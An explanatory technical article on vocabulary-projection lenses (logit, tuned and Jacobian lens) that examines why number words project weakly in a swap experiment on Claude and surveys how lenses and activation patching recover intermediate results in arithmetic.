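# Reading numbers in language models by projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary

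## How a vocabulary projection reads a hidden state, and how numbers become tokens

A vocabulary projection turns a vector from an intermediate stage of a language model's computation into a ranked list of words. Researchers use the list to see which concepts are active in the model before it writes anything. When a model is asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, for example, "Japan" may rank near the top, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs.

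Numbers are an awkward case for vocabulary projection. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a new projection, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that number words line up with this lens less well than the names of countries, months or animals do. How to interpret that result depends on what a projection measures and how numbers enter a model's vocabulary.

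### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and digits. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the first of these methods appeared, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token usually includes the space before it, so "seven" at the start of a line and " seven" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens.

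Each token starts out as a vector from an embedding table. From there on a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector at each token position and changes it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state there. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

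h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Attention, one component of the layer, also lets a position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. In the largest GPT-2, the vectors have 1,600 entries and pass through 48 layers. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, they have 2,560 entries and pass through 34 layers. The vectors can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer.

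The model turns its final hidden state into a prediction using the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final hidden state. The model uses the same matrix at every position and applies it only after the last layer.

### The logit lens, step by step

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied that last conversion to hidden states from earlier layers and called the method the logit lens. "Logit" is the usual word for a raw score.

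Take the prompt "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" and stop the model halfway up, at the last word. Normalisation comes first. The model's own final step rescales the vector to a standard size and weights its coordinates, and the lens applies the same step, because hidden states differ in length from layer to layer. The next operation multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score per token, tens of thousands in all. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. This changes the spacing between tokens but never their order. Finally one sorts the tokens and reads off the top few, or looks up the rank of a token one cares about. In one line:

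logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The formula treats the layers above ℓ as if they added nothing, so it assumes that a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the output. But as nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return gibberish. The post gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the coordinates tend to carry over. Also, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

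On GPT-2, the lists from very early layers were nonsense or crude guesses, the middle layers gave words of the right general kind, and the later layers refined them. After the words "model with 175", an intermediate layer ranked "million" first, while the final prediction was a comma (the true next word was "billion"). The post described the lens as showing "some of what is going on, not all of it".

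Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased. In one GPT-Neo model, the average probabilities it gave to vocabulary items differed from the model's real averages by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models of very different sizes differ by only 0.0068 bits. These problems were partly due to drift, meaning that the further apart two layers are, the more the statistics of their hidden states differ.

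### Two ways to correct for the layers in between

Belrose and colleagues put a learned map in front of the unembedding. Each layer gets its own matrix A_ℓ, which re-expresses the hidden state in the coordinates of the final layer, and its own constant vector b_ℓ, which stands in for whatever the skipped layers add on average:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, starting from the identity map, to bring the lens output close to the model's final prediction. KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, measures the gap between the two. This method assumes that the eventual prediction is what we want to read at layer ℓ. The lens can therefore use any feature of the hidden state that helps predict the final output, whether or not that state already represents the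 predicted word.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from cause and effect. If one changed the hidden state at layer ℓ very slightly, how would the final hidden state change? For a single prompt the answer is a Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives: the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th coordinate of the final hidden state per unit of small change in the j-th coordinate at layer ℓ. A change at position t can reach the top of the network at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these:

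J_ℓ = E over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The prompts are 1,000 128-token passages of text like that used in pretraining, and the result is one square matrix per layer. The code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the reference implementation sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt, where hidden states have unusual statistics. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, Gurnee and colleagues also take the derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists. These choices don't seem to matter much, since their variants gave fairly consistent results and a lens averaged over only ten prompts already beat the other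 two lenses.

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives exactly the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, used this to check its code and found a difference of zero.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a direction's general effect with its effect in that particular context, and averaging over prompts keeps the general part. The lens includes later positions because a model can retrieve a word well before that word is likely to appear. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", well before it is clear that anyone will ask about a sport. A lens based only on the next word will tend to miss this, because "basketball" is a good guess only for some later word. The reviewer adds that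 J-lens variants limited to the present token do only mildly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

However, the J-lens assumes that a small change has a roughly linear effect and that this effect is similar across contexts. If a direction promotes one word in some contexts and another in others, the contributions partly cancel in the average.

Each lens also gives every token a direction in the residual stream, called its lens vector. For the J-lens, this vector is J_ℓᵀ u, where u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. One can measure the cosine between a single token's lens vector and the hidden state instead of ranking the whole vocabulary. This cosine, called the concept's loading, runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the two vectors are nearly orthogonal.

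There are more tokens than hidden-state coordinates, so a sum of enough lens vectors can typically reproduce any hidden state. To make the category meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of hidden states that can be written as a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. The part of a real hidden state that fits this description never accounted for more than 10% of the variance at any layer. A good deal of the model's processing happens in the rest of the hidden state, outside J-space.

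### How the three lenses compare

On the planet prompt, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows "color" first, then "Mars" at higher layers, then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in roughly the same upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, so "Mars" could appear only further down its list, if at all.

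Gurnee and colleagues then tested this on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the text nor the next word. They measured how high each lens ranked that concept at the lens's best layer. The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and large for foreign-language prompts, orders of operations, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the evocative passages and the rhymes, where the next token is a full stop or a line break and so gives no hint of the concept.

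Interventions supported the same conclusion. On the two-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction from the hidden state disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. In a second test, the team swapped one concept for another along their lens vectors and left the rest of the hidden state alone. Swaps using the J-lens changed the answer more often than swaps using the other lenses.

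The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they built the J-lens to show what comes before the output, which seems reasonable. Which lens is best therefore depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues also designed the concept test on which the J-lens did best, and its target concepts were all single tokens.

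Outside work partly supports them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that in Gemma-3-4B the J-lens picks up an answer a layer or two before the logit lens does. The logit lens was clearly better for making the model say a given word by adding that word's direction to the hidden state at the last position. Its direction worked for at least 90% of items from layer 6 to 8 on, depending on the task, while the J-lens direction needed layer 22 to 30. Only the J-lens direction worked for changing what later positions pick up from a country's name. For the same word, the two directions have an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 near the top, so they are close to unrelated for much of the network.

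In roughly the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gives meaningful lists. *R-lens*, a 2026 post on a modified J-lens for open models, suggests that this is partly due to limitations of the lens, so those layers may still hold verbal content. The modified lens changes how errors build up during the derivative calculation, which makes early layers more legible. At the word "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the ordinary J-lens ranked "Italy" below 1,000.

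### How tokenizers split numbers

Every lens vector belongs to a token, so a number can have a lens vector only if the tokenizer gives it its own token. Tokenizers differ in which numbers they represent this way.

Language models commonly split numbers into tokens in one of two ways. The simpler scheme gives each digit its own token, so "347" becomes "3", "4", "7". PaLM, the first Llama models and Qwen do this, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and so does Gemma 2. The other scheme has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so "347" is a single token. OpenAI adopted it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024). OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llama models also use it.

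Longer numbers need several tokens under either scheme. Llama 3.1 8B, which *IGC* (2025) examined, splits digits into groups of three from left to right and leaves any remainder at the end, so "12345" becomes "123" and "45". The token "123" therefore represents 123 when it stands alone but 12,300 in "12345".

In an older approach, the tokenizer learns its number tokens from how often strings occur in text, so some numbers have no single token. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999. Singh and Strouse noted that Anthropic's Claude models still used this approach in 2024. Their remark predates the Claude models in the J-lens experiments, so it is uncertain how those models divide larger numbers.

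The scheme affects what a projection could show even in principle. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes the point with the sum 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens must have the whole answer ready in one pass through its layers, because its next token is "578". A model with single-digit tokens needs only the "5", and can leave the remaining digits to later passes. Just before the answer, a lens on the first model might list "578". On the second model no such entry exists. The reviewer of the J-lens paper raises the same problem with twenty-two: a model that splits numbers into digits probably still has some direction for the quantity, but no token carries it. (That is the reviewer's guess, and a plausible one. The review offers no measurement of it.)

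Small numbers don't have this problem, but they have a different one. Seven has a token under every scheme, and in fact has quite a few: the digit "7", the words "seven" and " seven", their capitalized forms, and their counterparts in French, Chinese or any other language the vocabulary covers. Each has its own row in the unembedding matrix and hence its own lens vector. Other words also have variants, such as "France" and " France", but few have a second written form as common as a numeral. The numeral also appears where it doesn't mean the quantity seven, as in dates, version numbers and telephone numbers, and inside "17" and "70" in models that tokenize each digit separately. A lens can show a mix of forms. When Claude silently counted the characters in a line of text, "forty" appeared alongside "39" and "41". An experimenter who looks up only " seven" may therefore miss a seven that the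 lens ranks highly in another form.

### What it means to project weakly

A concept projects weakly when the token that names it gets a low score or rank, or when the hidden state has a small cosine with that token's lens vector. Rank and cosine can disagree because only rank depends on how the other tokens score. Low values are normal. If the whole J-space component holds at most 10% of a typical hidden state's variance, its cosine with that state is at most about 0.3, and the cosine for a single lens vector will usually be lower. "Weak" is therefore relative to other concepts at similar layers, with no absolute threshold.

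Suppose a hidden state has two perpendicular parts (the figures here are invented): 1 unit along the lens vector for " seven", which has length one, and 7 units along another direction, w, which the model uses for the quantity seven. The hidden state's length is the square root of 50, about 7.1, so its cosine with the " seven" vector is 0.14. An unrelated token whose lens vector also has length one, is perpendicular to that of " seven", and has a cosine of 0.2 with w would score 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. It would rank above " seven", which scores 1, and enough such tokens would push " seven" far down the list. The quantity would still be available at full strength to any later layer that reads w, or to a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a known property from hidden states.

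Real models show the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for verb tense, removed its J-space component, and gave Claude sentences in the past tense. The probe's value rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

Zahedi and colleagues found a case in which information that the J-lens largely misses drives the model's answer. They gave Gemma-3-4B a series of examples and then a word to turn into its opposite or into French. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked that word only about 200th at the word's own position, whereas it ranks a country's name first or second at the country's own position from layer 1 on. Swapping the word for another along their lens vectors changed the answer at most 7% of the time. Copying over the entire hidden state from a prompt with the other word changed it 80 to 88% of the time, so the hidden state did contain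 the word and the model used it.

Their explanation relies on the averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, so that effect survives in J_ℓ, while a word with many senses has effects that vary until the context settles which sense applies. Consistent with this, the words in the two tasks that had more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. For "comfortable", the J-lens returned formatting tokens through layer 12 and did not place the word in its top five until layer 23, after the later positions had already received the information they used from it.

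## The experiment in which number words projected weakly

Gurnee and colleagues found the weak result for number words while testing whether Claude keeps one representation of a concept that many separate operations can use. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. If Claude has a shared representation of France, the part of the network that retrieves capitals and the part that retrieves languages should both use it. Replacing it with the representation of China should then change both answers.

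### The lens-coordinate swap

They made the replacement with a lens-coordinate swap. Let v_s be the lens vector of the source, meaning the concept in the prompt, and v_t the lens vector of the target that replaces it. For a hidden state h at one layer and one position, the swap is:

V = [v_s v_t]

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The matrix V has the two vectors as its columns. Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives two coordinates, c_s and c_t, the amounts of v_s and v_t whose sum comes closest to h. (Taking the inner product of h with each vector instead would count their overlap twice, because lens vectors are usually not perpendicular.) The function σ swaps the two coordinates. The last line replaces the old combination in h with the new one and leaves everything in h that is perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

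Multiplied out, the last line becomes:

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The size of the edit therefore depends on how much more the hidden state contains of the source than of the target. If c_s is 3 and c_t is 0, the swap makes them 0 and 3. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a double-strength version that multiplies the added term by α = 2. In the same example this gives −3 and 6, which is no longer an exchange because the source becomes negative and the target becomes twice the source's original value.

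The model would normally complete the prompt "the capital of France is" with "Paris". The experimenters swap the coordinates on the "France" and "China" lens vectors at every token position, throughout a band of intermediate layers. The model then answers "Beijing", even though the prompt still contains "France" and most of the hidden state is unchanged. The same edit changes the completion of "most people in France speak" to "Chinese" and that of "France is on the continent of" to "Asia". An edit that only made words about China more likely would not easily explain why the model gave the right one of the three each time. Later parts of the network seem to apply their own operation to the swapped-in vector.

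For number words, the operations were relations between numbers. As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "The number after seven is" and the swap replaces "seven" with "three". The normal answer is "eight", and a successful swap would produce "four". An answer of "three" would mean only that the edit had made the model output the swapped-in word.

### Results by category

The full experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four arguments, such as France and China for countries, and four functions, such as "capital of". Any argument can replace any of the other three, which gives 12 ordered pairs per function and 192 trials over the 16 functions. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the correct answer for the replacement argument became the model's most likely next token.

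At ordinary strength 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded (40%), and at double strength 101 did (53%). *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, treats these totals as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept for different answers, though not that the concept controls the answer perfectly. That seems a fair reading, but the totals hide very large differences between the categories. At ordinary strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none of 48. The other 34 successes must have come from the 96 trials with months and animals. The appendix describes the month swaps as partly successful and the animal swaps as rarely successful.

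When a swap failed, the model's top answer was typically still the correct one for the original argument. This makes it unlikely that the edits simply damaged the model, which would have produced all kinds of wrong answers. It also makes strict scoring, such as rejecting "4" when "four" was expected, an unlikely explanation for many of the failures. The target's answer often appeared further down the ranking, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that an ordinary swap moves the hidden state in the right direction but not far enough.

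The double-strength results partly support this. Only six country trials had failed, so at least 19 of the 25 additional successes came from the other three categories, though the total doesn't show how many involved number words. Success at double strength is also weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the model on its own may never produce a hidden state with a strongly negative amount of "seven".

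Gurnee and colleagues then compared swap success with loading, the cosine from the previous section. For this experiment they computed loading in the unmodified run and averaged it over the position of the argument (such as the word "France") and the position from which they read the answer. The source concept's loading predicted success well. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

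This relation is less informative than it appears. The multiplied-out formula shows that a hidden state with little of the source along v_s receives only a small edit, unless it contains a lot of the target, and a small edit will rarely change the model's answer. Low loading and failed swaps therefore partly reflect the same fact, that little of the hidden state lies along the lens vector the experimenters chose. Neither measurement shows where the model stores the rest of its information about the number.

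### Three explanations

The model appears able to handle number words, since its unmodified answers were the baseline for judging each swap. The number must be somewhere in its computation. Gurnee and colleagues offered two interpretations without choosing between them. The model might compute with small integers outside the workspace, or its working representation of a small integer might not align with the J-lens vector for the corresponding number token.

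In both interpretations, they assume that the low loading was measured accurately. A third possible explanation is that the measurement is at fault.

The weak projection may be a measurement artefact, where the number does lie along token directions but the score or the intervention understates it. For example, a model might spread "seven" over the vectors for " seven", "Seven" and "7". A swap that exchanges only one of them would leave the others in place, and they could still produce the original answer.

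**Format mismatch.** The model stores the number in the hidden state and uses it, but the directions that encode the number don't match any single token's lens vector. This corresponds to the misalignment Gurnee and colleagues suggested.

**Separate processing.** Dedicated circuits handle the number without passing it through the token-aligned space. This corresponds to their suggestion that the model computes outside the workspace.

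If the explanation is format mismatch, the model represents quantities in some code other than number words. The J-lens cannot name a quantity held in such a code, even if many circuits read it, which is what Gurnee and colleagues mean by a workspace. They describe this possibility as an instance of a known limitation, the restriction of the lens to the model's vocabulary.

This is a slightly unusual instance of the limitation. Their standard example is a word such as "photosynthesis", which takes several tokens. For such words they built an extended lens, the template lens, which derives a word's direction from passages that lead up to it. A small number word already has a lens vector. If format mismatch is the correct explanation, that vector points in the wrong direction for this task, and adding longer words to the vocabulary would not help by itself.

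A language experiment in the same paper shows separate processing most clearly. Claude read a passage in Spanish while the experimenters swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, but only the question about the author depended on it.

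This comparison also shows that separate processing does not by itself predict a low loading. "Spanish" was visible in the lens during the continuation task, but the model didn't rely on it there. Explaining the number-word result by separate processing also requires assuming that the number enters the token-aligned space only faintly or not at all. That does happen in some tasks. For example, the model can use a running count of characters to break lines while no number appears in the lens. But the swap experiment does not establish that it happens for "seven".

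Format mismatch and separate processing differ in whether different operations share the representation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and made the remark about twenty-two, argues that a concept which many circuits write and read should have one consistent direction at each layer, for much the same reason that programmers give modules a common interface. If only one circuit reads what another specific circuit produces, the two may not use the shared direction. So under format mismatch, one direction for "seven" should work for several number relations, whereas under separate processing, a direction that works for one relation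 might have no effect on another.

The explanations can also be true together. A model could keep a weak copy of the number along the " seven" vector for outputting the word, a stronger copy in another code for arithmetic, and a lookup circuit for very common relations. The experiment would then measure only the weak copy, and imperfectly.

### How much 48 failures can show

None of the 48 trials succeeded, but they are far from independent. They reuse four number words and four relations, and whatever makes one swap fail for "seven" probably makes others fail too. If the trials were independent, the usual binomial calculation would put the true success rate below about 7%, with 95% confidence. If we treat the four words as the sample instead, zero successes out of four is compatible with a success rate as high as about 50% among other number words. The experiment is therefore strong evidence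 that these swaps fail for these words in these prompts, but much weaker evidence about numbers in general.

The categories also differ in the kind of task: each country prompt requires a stored fact about the argument, while the number prompts require a relation between quantities. Because the arguments and the functions change together, we cannot tell from the experiment whether "seven" is represented unusually or whether number relations are an unusual kind of task. One could separate the two by testing stored facts about numbers, or relations of order between months. Some of the month functions may already be of this kind, and months did fall between countries and numbers. All the number-word trials failed at ordinary strength, so there were no differences in outcome among them for loading to explain. Loading appears to predict their failure only when they are compared with the other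 categories.

Averaging the loading over two positions also hides differences that point towards different explanations. Suppose that one concept has a cosine of 0.2 at its own word and 0 where the model gives its answer, and that another has 0.1 at both (these values are invented). Both get a loading of 0.1. The first pattern would suggest that the model reads the number normally and then converts it into something else before answering. The second would suggest that no position holds much of the number in token form.

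Swaps can also fail for ordinary words, so the failure is less specific to numbers than the contrast with countries suggests. Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping an ordinary word in Gemma-3-4B works only in a certain range of layers. The range starts when the J-lens first shows both words and ends when the information has already reached the later positions that need it. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", swapping in "rural" gave "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20 and at four times the ordinary strength. At layer 12 the swap failed, and the lens showed formatting tokens for both words. From layer 21 on, the swap came too late. For "comfortable" and "unfold", there was no such range, and the swap failed at every layer.

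Gurnee and colleagues applied their swaps across a whole band of layers, so a narrow window inside the band should not have made them fail. An empty window would have made them fail, even if the model had no special code for quantity. Number words might resemble "comfortable" more than they resemble "France". Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an edit removes only part of the concept and also adds whatever is wrong with the vector. This favours a measurement artefact as at least part of the explanation, although his point is about concepts in general, not numbers in particular.

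### Replications and comments

No one seems to have published a replication of the number-word swaps on an open model yet, or a detailed comment on that result, though a small replication in a code repository would be easy to overlook. Outside work on the J-lens mostly concerns other experiments.

Nanda describes the most relevant replication attempt in his commentary. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts. Swapping the item that the model was about to name, as in "think of a sport", had a weak but positive effect. The results on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words replicated. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which Nanda attributes to the questions being too easy. The arithmetic result did not replicate. He thinks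 an error on their side or a less capable model could plausibly explain this, so the failure is hard to count as evidence for or against any explanation of the number-word result. They do not report repeating the experiment with four categories.

*JLence*, a code project, reimplemented the lens for four smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* tested how well the lens recovers the model's own next token on 60 prompts, and the J-lens lost at all 11 layers. This bears little on number words, because the J-lens is known to be weak at predicting the next token and the post's main test involved no swaps.

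A proper replication would be fairly easy. Anthropic's code release, *jacobian-lens*, fits the lens to open models and includes prompt sets for replication. According to its documentation, about 100 passages are enough to fit a usable lens. A useful test would include the country swaps, because a failure to swap "seven" and "three" would mean very little if "France" and "China" did not swap on the same model either.

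### Number words and numerals

The experiment also tested number words rather than digits, which could matter a lot. A model that reads "seven" might convert it into something closer to the token "7", and a swap between " seven" and " three" would then miss the representation the model uses. Swaps between numerals can succeed. When Claude had to report the length of a line of text, swapping the numbers in the forties with the corresponding ones in the sixties changed its answer from "46" to "65".

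The written form cannot be the full explanation, however. Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", where every number is a numeral. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had essentially no effect on the answer. Swapping the 7 made the corresponding new answer considerably more likely, but 49 remained the top answer. Swapping 21 or 42, the intermediate results the model had computed, did change the top answer. With 63 in place of 42, the model answered 70, which is 63 + 7. With 63 in place of 21, it answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

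This is a single sum, and no one seems to have tried the same comparison with number words. But it suggests that the numbers a model computes as intermediate results may project well while the numbers it reads project weakly, whether written as digits or words. The 192 trials could not have shown this difference, because every number in them appeared in the prompt.

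## Numbers that vocabulary projections do recover

Vocabulary projections recover quite a few numbers well, including 21 and 42, the two intermediate results that responded to swaps in that sum. Most of these are numbers the model computed itself.

### A sum traced through the layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the same calculation in Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model than Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus correctly answers 49. To do so, it has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, then double that to get 42, and neither number appears in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the last token, from which the model produces its answer, and recorded the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at each layer.

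The numbers 21, 42 and 49 are all absent from the lens through roughly the first third of the network. They then climb together, which may mean only that number tokens in general score higher once the arithmetic has begun. Around layer 71 they separate. 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers, which matches their order in the calculation.

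These layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth, because the team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and relabelled them from 0 to 100. A gap of eight is only two sampling steps, so the lens readings alone would be fairly weak evidence that 21 comes before 42.

In the appendix, Gurnee and colleagues run a second test using activation patching, which alters a hidden state during a run and measures how the output changes. To patch the first result, they averaged the hidden states from many prompts in which that result was some other number, v, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21. They then added the difference to the model's hidden state, one layer at a time. If v is 30, for example, a model that uses the altered value should answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67 instead of 49. For each layer, they compared the score of the answer implied by v with the score of 49.

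Patching 21 changed the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect at earlier or later layers. Patching 42 worked at around layer 79, and patching 49 worked only in the last few layers. The J-lens ranks each number first at these same depths. The patching results are independent evidence for the lens's readings because the patch doesn't use the lens. It adds the whole difference between two averages, whatever its direction, so it cannot show that the model holds 21 along the lens vector for "21". The swaps on Sonnet 4.5 are evidence for that, since they changed only the coordinates on two lens vectors and still redirected the answer.

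For Sonnet 4.5 the team also drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which lens vectors at one layer contribute to which lens vectors at the next. The graph contains 21, 42 and 49 in the expected order, with "doubled", a word that is not in the prompt, as an input to 42. When the team replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the model answered 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The number 2 never appears in the graph, and the model seems to have merged it with the multiplication sign into one operation that has a name. However, most of the influence on the answer flows through parts of the hidden state that no lens vector represents, so the graph leaves out much of the calculation.

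### Silent arithmetic and silent counting

In the sum, the model is about to output a number anyway. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this complication by asking Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. They read the J-lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The top tokens were "arithmetic" and "math" at lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", with "answer" and "equals" close by. In the last layers, the list switched to "edly", the fragment the model had to write next.

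The lens returned number words even though the prompt contains only numerals, so the lens vector for a small number word can pick up that number at least some of the time. This makes bad vectors a less plausible explanation for the failed number-word swaps, although reading a number is an easier test than swapping one.

Across many such trials, the team counted a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any copied token. This standard is lenient, but the success rate was close to zero when the prompt gave no instruction about the target, so the successes were not just stray numbers. Merely mentioning the target in the prompt produced nearly as high a success rate as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant made the rate much lower, but still above zero.

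The choice of token to read also matters. In another experiment, the model had to think about citrus fruits while doing the arithmetic. The fruit appeared at "ook" and the computed answer at "on", the word after "crookedly", and the two rarely appeared at the same token. Reading the lens only at "ook" would therefore have missed the answer. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task.

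The silent character count is less exact. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count the characters in each line of a passage, its projections at the end of a 40-character line showed "lines", "sentence" and "length", followed at higher layers by "forty". They also showed 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Gurnee and colleagues took the cases in which a number token ranked first and checked how often it equalled the true length. On Opus 4.5 it did so in 14% to 56% of cases, depending on how they phrased the instruction. Some phrasings were direct requests for a character count, and others were less direct requests for the column number.

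These percentages measure the accuracy of the lens readings, which may differ from how often the model would have given the right count if asked. Only exact matches count as correct, so a reading of 41 for a line of 40 characters is an error. The team suspects that the task is hard to perform and hard to specify. If so, some of the errors are the model's own miscounts, which the lens reads correctly. A model may also reach the right count before later layers override it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens on character-counting tasks to look for where this suppression happens. In any case, Claude's count appears in the lens only when the task calls for it as a number.

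### Arithmetic in open models

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude and found that the J-lens scored substantially higher than the logit lens on some types of prompts, including order-of-operations prompts. Their score combines how often the intermediate result appeared among the top k tokens for a range of values of k. A lens that always ranks the intermediate result first scores 1.

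The J-lens and the plain logit lens differ less on the silent-arithmetic prompt. Both show "nine" and then "seven", and the J-lens adds only the words "arithmetic" and "math" at lower layers. The tuned lens ranks "nine" below its next-word predictions. So the logit lens can recover intermediate numbers, and most outside work on arithmetic has used it.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) ran the largest such study, *Reading Between the Dots*, on two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model had to retrieve the atomic numbers of two elements and add them, such as 74 for tungsten and 6 for carbon. They inserted filler, such as a row of ten dots, between the question and the answer. Filler carries no information of its own, but it gives the model extra positions at which to compute, and both models answered more questions correctly with it.

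Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and every filler dot, ranked only the number tokens, and checked whether the top one was exactly right. The first addend showed up most strongly at the early dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both addends still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them.

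They then tested whether the model uses the information the lens finds. At chosen filler positions, they replaced the stored information that later positions read through attention with the corresponding information from a question with a different first element but the same second one. With 50 dots, replacing everything at the filler positions raised the other question's answer from about 88th to about 18th place. Replacing only the 12 positions where the lens had found the first addend produced 93% of that improvement. The other 41 positions contributed little (the filler region includes a few tokens besides the dots). The positions where the lens finds the addend are therefore mostly the ones that affect the answer, although a move to 18th place is a much weaker effect than the reliable changes of answer in the country swaps.

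For this task, a J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 found the numbers most clearly at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, and their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. The J-lens had a substantial advantage on Claude. One likely reason for the smaller gap here is that Brauer and colleagues ranked number tokens only against one another, which removes the word fragments that push a correct number down the logit lens's full list. The models and tasks also differ, so the two results don't really conflict. When one already knows to look for a number in the later layers, the choice between these two lenses may not matter much.

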